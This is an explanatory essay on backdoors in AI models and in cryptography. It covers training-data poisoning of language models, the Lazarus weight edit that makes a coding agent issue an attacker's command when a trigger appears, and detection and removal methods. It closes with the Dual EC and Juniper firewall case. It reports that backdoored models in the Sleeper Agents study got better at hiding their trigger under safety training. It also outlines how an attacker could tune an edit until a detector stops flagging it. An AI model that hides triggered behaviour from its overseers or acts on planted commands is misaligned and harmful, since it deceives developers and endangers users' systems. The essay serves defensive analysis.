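The documents also differ in length. Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain nearly as much text as 2,500 of Hu and colleagues' short ones. With 250 documents, Hu and colleagues used roughly an eighth as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues.

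At Graf and colleagues' rates, an attacker who wanted to get 250 comments into the training data would have to post about 6,300 on pages with comment sections, which a spam program could do. Getting 500,000 in would require posting nearly 13 million. Their test comments averaged under 40 words, so longer documents might get in at a different rate. An attacker could also publish the documents on his own websites, but Graf and colleagues didn't measure that route.

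### What later training removes

The best-known earlier study of whether backdoors last is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained backdoors into language models, including one that made a model write vulnerable code, and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. Adversarial training even made the models better at hiding the backdoor.

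Souly and colleagues summarize the same paper less bleakly. They report that the backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering, and that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective remedy, especially for smaller models.

The *Sleeper Agents* team had full control of the models when they put the backdoors in, so their work left open whether a stranger could plant equally durable ones through web pages. Hu and colleagues have shown that this is possible, at least in small models and with a lot of poisoned text.

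Other results since then are mixed. Souly and colleagues tried to train away their German backdoor by showing the models German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in Pythia. This is encouraging, but they knew the payload and trained directly against it. A developer who doesn't know that a certain file path makes the agent download a script has no reason to write examples that correct that behavior.

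That may also explain a 2024 finding that Souly and colleagues cite. Zhang and colleagues poisoned pretraining data and found that backdoors that produce gibberish survived later training, while backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly didn't. Safety training includes many harmful questions, so it works against the second kind even if nobody suspects a backdoor.

Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of what the poison had taught them after fine-tuning, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. The poison Graf and colleagues used had no trigger and praised one brand over its rival, such as one carmaker over another. At 0.1% poison, a model with 65 million weights preferred the favoured brand 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did, and 7.4 points of that remained after fine-tuning. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, the effect shrank from 19.0 points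 to 2.6. The experiments differ in too many ways to explain why their results disagree, but a general preference may be easier to disturb than a rule about a string that never appears in later training.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which backdoors planted in agents through poisoned examples of tool use could survive further training on trustworthy data. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) lists several studies that treat fine-tuning on clean data as a remedy requiring few resources, and one in which the poisoning outlasted it. A developer might remove a backdoor this way without knowing it was there, but can't count on doing so.

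### What vetting the text would cost

Training on text that nobody has checked is a design choice. If a token is three-quarters of a word, and a developer hired people to read 250 words a minute for $20 an hour, checking 100 billion tokens would take 5 million hours and cost $100 million. Checking the 11 trillion tokens that a very large model could use would cost $11 billion. Even then, most readers would see nothing wrong with a poisoned document that looked like an ordinary note about a setup script.

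Software can read far more cheaply. Assuming a small language model costs ten cents per million tokens, checking 100 billion tokens would cost $10,000, and 11 trillion would cost $1.1 million. The developer could also make the filter overcautious, since wrongly discarding 1% of good text would do little harm.

The hard part of filtering is catching nearly all the poisoned documents. A filter that stops 99% of 25,000 still lets 250 through. Hu and colleagues argue that declarations give filters very little to detect, because they read like normal documents. They seem slightly too pessimistic about detecting their own attack. Each of their half a million documents has to contain the same command with the attacker's web address, so a program could list the addresses that recur in such commands. Popular software installers would also be on that list, so somebody would have to check it. An attack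 that needed only 250 documents would be much harder to spot this way.

Developers can also rely on provenance, a checkable record of where the data came from and whether anyone has changed it. To guard against attackers who buy expired domains, Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes. Six of the datasets they studied now do this. Computing hashes takes little compute, but the check also rejects harmless changes. A strict check would discard 62% of the 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online, because websites had resized or otherwise altered them.

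An even easier remedy for Wikipedia would be to hold each copy back for a day and apply its trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would raise the share of vandalism removed in time from 50% to 90%.

These measures can show that a page hasn't changed since someone recorded it, but the page may have been poisoned from the start. Carlini and colleagues say they have no comparable remedy for Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that most open training sets come from, because there is no trusted version to compare it with. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Models would then presumably learn less from forums where people answer each other's questions, and nobody seems to know how much worse the models would be as a result.

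So training a large general-purpose model only on vetted text isn't realistic yet. Skipping the hashes, the one-day delay or the search for suspicious commands is much harder to excuse.

Hu and colleagues think controlling what the agent can do is the more practical defence, because the payload is harmless until the computer runs it. An agent with least authority might not be allowed to run a script from an unknown server, or might have to ask the user first. People would lose some of the convenience of an agent that installs things by itself, and they might get used to clicking "yes".

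This doesn't help if the payload is hidden in the work the user asked for. A coding agent with a backdoor could write a subtle flaw into a company's software, using only the permissions it needs for its job, and the company would install the flaw itself. Hu and colleagues haven't shown that poisoned web pages can teach a model to do this, since their payload was always the same command. But the vulnerable code in *Sleeper Agents* was a payload of this kind, and safety training didn't remove the backdoor.

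## Backdoors written into a released model's weights

Planting a backdoor by poisoning web pages is slow, because the attacker has to wait for a developer to collect the text and train on it. Someone who can edit the weights can plant one directly. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) did this by changing fewer than ten neurons, the small units of calculation inside a model. The edited model produced the attacker's command when a trigger appeared in an agent's context, and otherwise behaved almost as before.

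The researchers, who work at Microsoft, call the attack Lazarus because it uses neurons that were practically dead. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports that one of them, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, had asked Claude to investigate whether someone could add a backdoor to a model without retraining it. Zeng and colleagues credit the central idea to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which found it on its own in February 2026.

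### A neuron as a switch

As a language model processes text, its layers add to a long list of numbers called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses this list to choose the next token.

Each neuron in the last layer compares the stream with patterns stored in its weights. If they match, it adds its own fixed set of numbers to the stream. In the models that Zeng and colleagues describe, the strength of this contribution is

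*a* = silu(*g*) × *u*, where silu(*g*) = *g* / (1 + e^−*g*)

The scores *g* and *u* measure how well the stream matches two patterns. The simplest version of Lazarus makes the two patterns identical, so *g* and *u* are equal. This makes the neuron work like a switch, since a score of 10 gives a strength of about 100 and a score of −10 gives about 0.005.

The attacker chooses the pattern so that the score is high only when the trigger is present, and chooses the neuron's output to favour one token. If this raises the token's final score by 10, its odds against any other token go up by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. A second neuron responds to the trigger followed by the payload's first token, and favours the second. A seven-token payload therefore takes about seven neurons, and seven tokens are enough for a command that downloads a script, as in Hu and colleagues' attack.

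Even if the trigger appeared much earlier in the text, the earlier layers have already carried information about it into the stream. The researchers trained simple classifiers on these numbers, and the classifiers could often detect the trigger after only a few examples. Some of their accuracy came from the surrounding text. They did better than chance even on text that stopped just before the trigger, presumably because certain strings tend to appear in certain kinds of task.

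Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model for command-line work, has more than 12,000 neurons in its last layer. The researchers picked seven whose removal barely changes the model's predictions. Each neuron has three sets of weights. If each set has about 4,000 numbers, which is typical for a model this size, the researchers edited about 84,000 of the model's 8 billion numbers, or 0.001%.

They fitted the edit to just 23 recorded agent sessions, seven with the trigger and 16 without. In new sessions with the trigger, the model predicted the whole payload at least 98.8% of the time. The larger Qwen3.6-27B did so only 51.0% of the time when the edit was fitted to 23 sessions, and 83.7% with 2,393. No model produced the payload without the trigger, but one of the Nemotron tests included only 2,169 sessions without the trigger. A test of that size has an 11% chance of missing a payload that appears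 in one in a thousand such sessions.

The success rates come from recorded sessions, so they don't measure how often an agent acting freely would carry out the attack. But TechRadar describes a live demonstration, with ten edited neurons, in which an agent worked normally for three turns and then issued the attacker's command after an ordinary error message. Different agent programs expect commands in different formats. When the researchers fitted one edit to many formats, it succeeded 26% of the time with one program, 75% with another and 40% with a third whose format the edit had not been fitted to.

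### Who can edit the weights

A Lazarus attacker has to change the weights file before the victim uses it. The attacker needs enough computing power to run the model and do a few hundred small training steps, but no access to the victim's computer or agent software. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that Microsoft had not seen real attackers use the technique. It adds that an attacker could reach the weights through a stolen account or a break-in at a company's model storage, so companies that keep their weights secret are exposed too.

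An attacker doesn't have to break in to tamper with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights, edit them and upload the result as a new version. Many people run versions that strangers have compressed to fit a smaller computer, trained further or merged with other models. In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited an open model to repeat a chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. According to Zeng and colleagues, the edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

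Retraining a model is also cheap. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the security company Semgrep, trained an open-weight model to write code that lets attackers run commands on other people's machines. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI model* reports that this took ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100. The report doesn't mention a trigger, and a model that writes dangerous code all the time is easier to catch than one that does so only when triggered.

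In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) from Microsoft's security teams warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

A model file can also contain ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanning as a first line of defence, but explains that a backdoor in the weights is a different problem, because the model has learned a conditional instruction and the file contains no malicious program to find.

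### Why ordinary tests miss it

Companies usually test a model by giving it tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the original Qwen model solved 41 of 88, and each of two versions with Lazarus backdoors solved 37. With one attempt per task, a gap of four could easily be due to chance. A tester who had only the edited model wouldn't see the gap, because they would have no original score to compare.

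She would have to try the trigger to see the payload. Suppose she knows that the trigger consists of ordinary words from a list of 50,000, and she can test 1,000 candidates a second.

| Words in the trigger | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50 seconds |
| 2 | 2.5 billion | 29 days |
| 3 | 125 trillion | about 4,000 years |

In practice she wouldn't know how long the trigger is, and it might work only during a certain kind of task. Trying phrases that resemble the trigger would give her little help, since Souly and colleagues' models mostly ignored them. She would also have to recognise the payload, which is easy if it is a strange command but hard if it is a subtle flaw in a long program.

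### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can plant a much better backdoor than one activated by a three-word trigger. The results cover classifiers, such as a model a bank uses to approve or reject loans, and the attacker is the company that trained the model.

The first construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The attacker gives the model a checker that treats some unimportant digits of each loan application as a signature on the rest. The model gives the answer the attacker wants if the signature is valid, and otherwise gives the same answer as a model without the backdoor.

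A tester would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the two models differ. A common kind of signature has 512 bits, so there are about 10^154 possibilities for each application, and no shortcut is known. For someone who can only query a model, "undetectable" means that no efficient method will find an input on which the backdoored model and the honest one disagree, except with negligible probability, even if they can query both side by side. Someone who intercepts one of the attacker's applications can't use it to make another that triggers the backdoor.

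This proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. They do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on such functions. The construction works for any model big enough to contain a signature checker, which in principle includes language models. But someone who read the weights might notice the checker, even though she couldn't produce a valid trigger.

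The second result is about people who can read the weights. Let *D* be any efficient test that receives the complete model and answers 1 if it thinks there is a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

|Pr[*D*(backdoored weights) = 1] − Pr[*D*(honest weights) = 1]| is negligible

In other words, nobody with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than guessing, even with the training data in hand.

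They proved this for random Fourier features, a method from 2007. Such a model draws random vectors *w* and random numbers *b*, calculates cos(2π(*w*·*x* + *b*)) for each pair, and learns only how much weight to give each cosine. The attacker trains the model honestly but cheats when drawing the vectors. He picks a secret vector *s* and draws each *w* so that *w*·*s* is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *s* to a loan application then turns every angle by half a circle:

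cos(2π(*w*·(*x* + *s*) + *b*)) ≈ −cos(2π(*w*·*x* + *b*))

All the cosines change sign, so the total does too, and a rejection becomes an approval. To anyone who doesn't know *s*, the vectors look like ordinary random ones. Telling them apart would require solving continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers expect to be too hard even for quantum computers.

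Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with a single hidden layer of random neurons. Their proof assumes that it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data when the pattern involves only a few of the variables.

The result about hiding backdoors from people who read the weights doesn't apply to any language model in use today, because every layer of a language model is trained on data. It therefore doesn't show that reading a language model's weights is pointless. But nobody has proved that every backdoor in a language model leaves a trace.

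### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that a defender can sometimes cancel a backdoor's effect without knowing whether the model has one.

A simplified example shows the idea. A customs office uses a model to calculate duty, and the correct duty is a fixed rate for each kind of goods, added up. A smuggler has planted a backdoor that gives one peculiar shipment *x* a duty of almost nothing. The office draws up a random list of other goods, *r*, and asks the model for the duty on both together and on *r* alone:

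duty(*x*) = duty(*x* + *r*) − duty(*r*)

The model receives *x* only when it is mixed with random goods, which hide the trigger. If the model is wrong about 1% of random lists, this calculation is wrong at most about 2% of the time. If the office runs it five times with new lists and takes the majority answer, the smuggler succeeds less than once in 10,000 attempts.

The office doesn't need to see the weights, but it must know what kind of rule the correct answers follow. The proofs cover answers that are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to a "Fourier-heavy" one, which roughly means that a few simple repeating patterns explain much of the function. The model must also be right about most ordinary inputs. Good summaries and computer code don't follow any known rule of this kind, and nobody can add a random email to a request and then subtract its effect from the answer.

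For language models, researchers have experiments but no such proofs. One idea is for the defender to plant a second backdoor and then remove it, in the hope that this also removes the first. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tried this on backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. They assume the defender has the weights and knows the attacker's goal, but not the trigger.

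The researchers first measured how each trigger changes the numbers a model computes internally. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type caused changes with a similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types, such as an invented word and an imitation of Shakespeare. The researchers then trained the models on 200 examples that paired a trigger of their own with harmful answers, and then on 200 that paired the same trigger with proper refusals. They report that this greatly weakened the unknown backdoor and preserved most of the model's usefulness.

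In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) put eight backdoors with three-word triggers into models from three families and removed them one at a time. Each removal took 20 training steps and used 20,000 texts, about 200 of which contained the trigger. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that switched the model to German also removed the one that switched it to French. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers removed none of the backdoors.

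But two of their backdoors made the model write a fixed sentence, and these still worked almost every time after the researchers had removed other kinds of backdoor. This is a risk for agents, because a command that downloads a script is also fixed text.

A defender can also think she has removed a backdoor when she has only changed it. Some methods train a model to give the attacker's answer less often. Suppose a trigger makes a model file every news story under "Sports". Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) point out in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* that making "Sports" less likely necessarily makes the other labels more likely, so the trigger may simply start producing "Business". The backdoor would then seem completely removed in a test that counts only wrong "Sports" labels. Their method trains the model to treat a text the same with and without the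 trigger, but the defender must already know the trigger or have reconstructed it.

### Searching for the trigger and reading the weights

For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors to test whether a defender could find the triggers. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour she is worried about, but has no training data or clean version of the model.

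Three methods used the model's own gradients to search for the trigger, but none ever found it. They instead produced general-purpose jailbreaks, which work whether or not a model has a backdoor. A much simpler method succeeded whenever the backdoor itself worked. It tried about 24,000 random tokens on 150 prompts each, some 3.6 million trials, and ranked the tokens by how often they caused the bad behaviour.

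However, the researchers had added the real trigger to the list of candidates, so the result shows that a defender can recognise a trigger once she tries it, but not that she would think of trying it. Testing all pairs of those tokens would increase the number of trials from 3.6 million to about 86 billion. Hughes and colleagues suggest a more modest warning sign, which is that some models with backdoors become unusually easy to jailbreak in general.

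Microsoft's trigger scanner, from February 2026, extracts candidate triggers from the model itself. A model may reproduce poisoned training examples it has memorised, just as it may reproduce a novel, and those examples contain the trigger. AI News (2026) reports that the scanner also uses the model's internal attention patterns and requires no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. Microsoft tested it on 47 models with backdoors, and it detected 36 of the 41 whose backdoors produce a fixed output.

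Bouger and colleagues found these backdoors the hardest to remove, so the two approaches might complement each other. But the scanner may well miss a Lazarus edit. The attacker can calculate the new weights without training the model on any poisoned text, so the model may have no such text to leak.

Zeng and colleagues therefore looked for traces of Lazarus in the weights themselves. They gave two AI models up to two hours to inspect each of 114 edited and 103 unedited models, without an original for comparison.

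| Auditor | Inspected model | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unedited | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unedited | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

It is worth taking seriously when either auditor flags a model, but an all-clear is much less useful. Astra never gave one, and Opus 5.5 gave one to 41% of the edited models.

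They also built a small statistical detector that looks for neurons with unusually large weights and other signs of the attack. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. If one in a thousand models on a sharing site had a backdoor, the detector would, at these rates, flag about 9,760 of every 100,000 models, and only 91 of those would have a backdoor.

Even this may be optimistic, because the detector had trained on edits of the same kind to the same three models. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, argues in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that catching experimental edits doesn't prove that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. Such an attacker could, for instance, run the detector on his own edit and keep adjusting the edit until the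 detector no longer flags it.

All of these defenders have the weights, but they differ in what else they need.

| Defence | Original weights | Attacker's aim | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's trigger scanner | No | No | No |
| Zeng and colleagues' detector | No | No, but examples of the same attack | No |
| Hughes and colleagues' list of tokens | No | Yes | Must be on the list |
| Iwahana and colleagues' second backdoor | No | Yes | No |
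| Chapagain and colleagues' retraining | No | Yes | Known or reconstructed |
| Comparison with the original | Yes | No | No |

### Comparing a model with its original

The most reliable way to catch an edit like Lazarus is to compare the suspect weights with the originals. A computer can subtract one set from the other and list every difference, so the defender doesn't have to guess what an unaltered neuron looks like. Papailiopoulos told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and that reliable detection requires the original weights.

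*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that comparing weights and scanning them serve related but different purposes. A comparison shows what has changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change is harmless. This is easy if the model is supposed to be an exact copy. If somebody has compressed it or trained it further, almost every weight will differ slightly. A crude Lazarus edit should still stand out, because it changes a few sets of weights by a lot. But a backdoor added through extra training, like Paxton-Fear's, would probably be spread across many weights and look like any other extra training.

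A user can check that a copy is exact without downloading the original. The publisher computes a hash of the file and signs it with a secret key. The user's computer then recomputes the hash and checks the signature, and the check fails if even one weight has changed. A model with 8 billion weights typically takes up 16 gigabytes, so a computer that reads one gigabyte a second can check it in 16 seconds. The computer should repeat the check from time to time, since an intruder may change the file after installation.

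A signature proves who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. But a stranger can sign his own backdoored model, and a company's signature will be valid even if an employee added a backdoor to the weights before the company signed them. So the user also needs a list of publishers she trusts. According to the Russian news report *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), Microsoft is adding checks of a model's origin, trusted publishers and signatures to Foundry, its platform for companies that build with AI.

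Running weights that nobody has compared with the publisher's is therefore a design choice, and anyone who uses official releases can easily change it. Changing it is harder for people who rely on the thousands of versions that strangers have modified, because they would have to start from a signed original and do the compression or extra training themselves, or pay someone they trust to do it.

Signing a model doesn't protect buyers from a backdoor that was there before the publisher signed it, whether it came from poisoned web pages, a dishonest employee or the maker itself. The 2022 theorem shows that, as long as digital signatures remain secure, a buyer who can only query the model can't rule out a backdoor with any feasible amount of testing. It is still unknown whether a buyer who can read a language model's weights could rule one out.

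Even the backdoor in random Fourier features depends on a choice, because it works only if the maker draws the random numbers in private. If the numbers came from a public source that the maker couldn't influence, outsiders could repeat the training and check that they got the same weights. For a large language model, repeating the training would cost about as much as the original run, and it would also reproduce any backdoor that came from poisoned text.

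## Dual EC: a deliberate backdoor taken over by an outsider

A model's maker can hide a backdoor in random numbers that it draws in private. Dual EC, a random number generator that NIST made a federal standard in 2006, had a similar weakness because its designers chose one of its constants in private. They worked at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American ones. In 2012, someone broke into an American company that used Dual EC and replaced the constant.

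### A constant that nobody would explain

Encryption depends on random numbers. Some are secret keys, and others are nonces, which a computer sends openly and uses only once to keep each connection distinct. A generator turns a little physical randomness into a long stream of numbers, and its internal state determines all the numbers that follow. So nobody must be able to work out the state from a nonce.

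Dual EC relies on two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) trace how the generator became a standard. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". He wrote that there was another way to generate Q, but that the NSA had vetoed that idea and he wasn't allowed to discuss it publicly.

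Niels Ferguson, a cryptographer at Microsoft, told a standards committee in 2005 that whoever chose the points might be able to predict the generator's output. The NSA answered that it had generated them "in a secure, classified way". NIST then explained in an appendix how users could make their own points, but advised them not to, and products that used their own points couldn't get federal certification under its rules. Academics also showed that the output wasn't properly random, and Dual EC was thousands of times slower than the alternatives. NIST still put it in the standard, next to three other generators.

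In August 2007 Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow presented the attack at a cryptography conference. They pointed out that outsiders couldn't know whether the designers had kept the secret number that would open a backdoor, but they didn't accuse anyone of planting one. NIST told a critic it had no evidence that anyone had this number, and left Dual EC in the standard.

Most academic cryptographers assumed that nobody would use Dual EC after that. In September 2013, when newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, cryptographers learned that dozens of commercial products included the generator. It was also the default in a widely used software library from the security company RSA. NIST immediately advised against using Dual EC. NIST (2014) dropped it from the draft of a revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the public's lack of confidence.

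### From one output to all the later ones

Adding two points on an elliptic curve gives a third, and *s*P means P added to itself *s* times. A computer can calculate *s*P quickly even if *s* is a 256-bit number, but no known method can recover *s* from P and *s*P alone in a realistic time.

Dual EC's state is such a number, *s*. Writing x( ) for the first coordinate of a point, each step works like this:

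output = x(*s*Q), without its first 16 bits

next state = x(*s*P)

Suppose for now that an eavesdropper sees the whole of x(*s*Q). The equation of the curve gives him the second coordinate, apart from a plus or minus sign that makes no difference here, so he has the point *s*Q. He still can't work out *s*. But if he knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q, he doesn't need to:

*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

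The first coordinate of *s*P is the generator's next state. An attacker who knows this state can run the generator forwards and calculate every later number, including the secret keys.

The same trick works with ordinary numbers on a clock with 101 hours, where every multiple of 101 counts as zero. Let Q be 7 and *d* be 5, so P is 35. If the state is 12, the output is 12 × 7 = 84. The next state is 12 × 35 = 420, which is 16 on this clock. The eavesdropper sees 84, multiplies it by 5 and also gets 420, or 16.

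Anyone can find *d* on the clock by a kind of division, but finding *d* for two given points on the real curve is as hard as recovering *s*. A designer, however, can easily pick *d* first and calculate a matching Q, and nobody can tell from the finished Q whether the designer did this.

The 16 missing bits slow the attack down only slightly. The eavesdropper tries all 65,536 ways of filling them in. About half don't correspond to any point on the curve. For each of the rest, he calculates the next output and compares it with what the device sent. If he can see two more bytes, each wrong guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching them, so an average of 0.5 wrong guesses remain, and a little more traffic eliminates any that do.

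Each additional hidden bit doubles the work. Bernstein and his colleagues helped test the attack on commercial software, after replacing Q with a point whose *d* they knew. The table gives their worst-case times on a small research cluster for two versions of RSA's library, with an extrapolation for 20 bytes.

| Bytes visible, out of 32 | Possibilities to try | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 65,536 | About 2 seconds |
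| 28 | 4.3 billion | About an hour |
| 20 | 8 × 10^28 | About 2 × 10^15 years |

### Juniper's firewalls

Juniper Networks sold NetScreen firewalls, which also encrypted traffic between a customer's offices in a virtual private network (VPN). In October 2008 it added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the firewalls' operating system. Juniper used its own Q and has never explained how it generated that Q.

Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues analyzed dozens of ScreenOS releases in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018), a revision of a 2016 paper. They found that the 2008 release made several other changes that together exposed Dual EC to attack.

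- Nonces grew from 20 bytes to 32, which moved the attack from the bottom row of the table to the top one. The researchers know of no cryptographic advantage to nonces longer than 20 bytes.
- The firewall began to prepare nonces in advance, usually before the secret numbers for the same connection. An eavesdropper who can only calculate forwards needs them in that order if he has recorded just one connection.
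- A second generator was supposed to scramble Dual EC's output, but it never ran. Two pieces of code shared a counter. One of them set it to 32, and the loop that should have started the second generator took this to mean that its work was done.

An accredited laboratory had certified the product without noticing that the second generator did nothing. In 2013, after the Snowden reports, Juniper told customers they were safe because of this second generator and because Juniper used its own Q.

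By then that Q was no longer in the product. Sometime before September 2012, somebody had got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q, along with the values the software used to test itself.

On the 101-hour clock, an intruder who wants to use 9 as his secret number needs a new Q that gives 35 when multiplied by 9. The new Q is 60, because 9 × 60 = 540, or 35 on the clock. If the state is again 12, the output is now 12 × 60 = 720, or 13. The intruder calculates 9 × 13 = 117, or 16, which is the correct next state. Someone who still uses the old secret number, 5, gets 5 × 13 = 65, which is the wrong state. So the swap gave the intruder access and shut out anyone who may have had it before.

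Juniper's official releases contained the intruder's Q for more than three years. Testing the output couldn't reveal the change, because the numbers looked as random as before to anyone without the new *d*. Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found "unauthorized code" during an internal review. The same announcement covered a master password that someone had hidden in the software by April 2013.

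Checkoway and colleagues bought one of the firewalls, installed their own Q and decrypted three VPN connections, using only the traffic from each one. A strong shared password would have protected some older types of connection.

Juniper first repaired the firewalls by restoring its old Q, and agreed to remove Dual EC only after press coverage of the research. Juniper Networks (2020) told Congress that Dual EC "neither caused nor aided" the intrusion. This may well be true of the break-in itself, since the intruders reached the source code by other means. But once inside, they could use Dual EC to make the firewalls usable for eavesdropping by changing a few constants. Without it, they would have had to add a lot of new code, which a reviewer would have been more likely to notice.

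Juniper could have used one of the other three generators in NIST's standard, all of which were faster. The designers could also have generated Q by a public procedure that left nobody knowing *d*. That would have taken almost no extra work, but the NSA had told Johnson not to discuss it. Neither choice would have kept intruders out of Juniper's source code, where they could plant a cruder backdoor without Dual EC, as they did with the master password.

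### Who did what

The mathematics and the swap are both certain. Juniper admits the swap, and outsiders confirmed it by comparing releases. The evidence about who was responsible is weaker.

According to slides NIST presented in December 2013, P and Q came from Dual EC's designers at the NSA. The evidence strongly suggests that the NSA kept *d*, but doesn't prove it. The New York Times wrote that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the agency engineered the weakness, and that it privately called its campaign for the standard "a challenge in finesse". The agency hasn't admitted this.

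Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency wanted Dual EC for its own use and was happy for others to choose different points. That is hard to reconcile with the rule that denied certification to anyone who chose different points. When the NSA's Michael Wertheimer defended the agency in a mathematics journal, Reyzin (2015) and many co-signers replied that he never directly denied that there was a backdoor.

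Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual EC its default. RSA said it would never knowingly have installed a backdoor, according to a later Reuters report carried by Claims Journal as *Spy Agency Ducks Questions About ‘Back Doors’ in Tech Products* (2020). In a message described in the same report, Juniper said it had added Dual EC because of a "customer requirement".

Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) identifies the customer as the US Department of Defense, which allegedly made some future contracts depend on Juniper using Dual EC. Its unnamed sources, a former intelligence official and three Juniper employees, say Juniper's engineers knew about the suspected backdoor and some were worried. The department wouldn't discuss the matter.

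Juniper blames the intrusion on a "nation-state hacking unit" but has never said which nation. Bloomberg names APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. China rejects such accusations. Bloomberg's account may be wrong in places. It dates the master password to 2014, but Checkoway and colleagues found it in a release from April 2013.

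Nobody has shown publicly that the intruders decrypted anything, or that anyone ever had the *d* for Juniper's original Q. Decrypting recorded traffic leaves no trace on the firewall. The NSA told Senator Ron Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report about the affair. According to Claims Journal, the agency later said it couldn't find the report.

### Can a backdoor be kept for the police?

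The Dual EC backdoor was secret, but governments have also asked openly for a way into encrypted products. They argue that most people accept that a judge can let the police search a house or tap a telephone. But if a company encrypts messages so that even it can't read them, a warrant won't let the police read them either, even when they are investigating a terrorist or someone who abuses children. American officials have called this problem "going dark" since 2014.

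William Barr, then the US attorney general, argued in a 2019 speech that no product is perfectly secure and that ordinary messaging apps don't protect nuclear launch codes. In his view, the right question is whether lawful access would add much to the risk that customers already run. Companies could, for example, encrypt a spare copy of each key so that only an authorised official could decrypt it. The NSA calls this kind of access NOBUS, short for "nobody but us".

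The best-known reply to calls for lawful access is *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Abelson, Anderson and other prominent computer scientists. It argues that well-designed systems delete each key after use, so that a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. Lawful access would require someone to keep a way of reading them. It would also make systems more complicated, and complicated systems have more security holes. The spare keys would be a valuable target for spies. Other governments would demand access too, and a company that had built it for the United States would find it hard to refuse China.

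The two sides could agree that the police have a legitimate need for access and still disagree about whether it can be limited to the people it is meant for. Barr thought the extra risk was manageable, while Abelson and colleagues thought nobody knew how to manage it across the whole internet.

Juniper's intruders could change the lock, so they didn't need to steal the government's key, which is the risk that much of this debate is about. Storing *d* securely would not have stopped them. Checkoway and colleagues therefore want anyone who proposes lawful access to prove that an outsider can't subvert it in this way.

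Advocates can reasonably answer that an openly designed system could publish its equivalent of Q, so that anyone could check that a product contained the right one. This would help a lot if someone checked every release. Customers could have examined the software that contained the altered Q, but outside researchers found it only after Juniper had announced that something was wrong.

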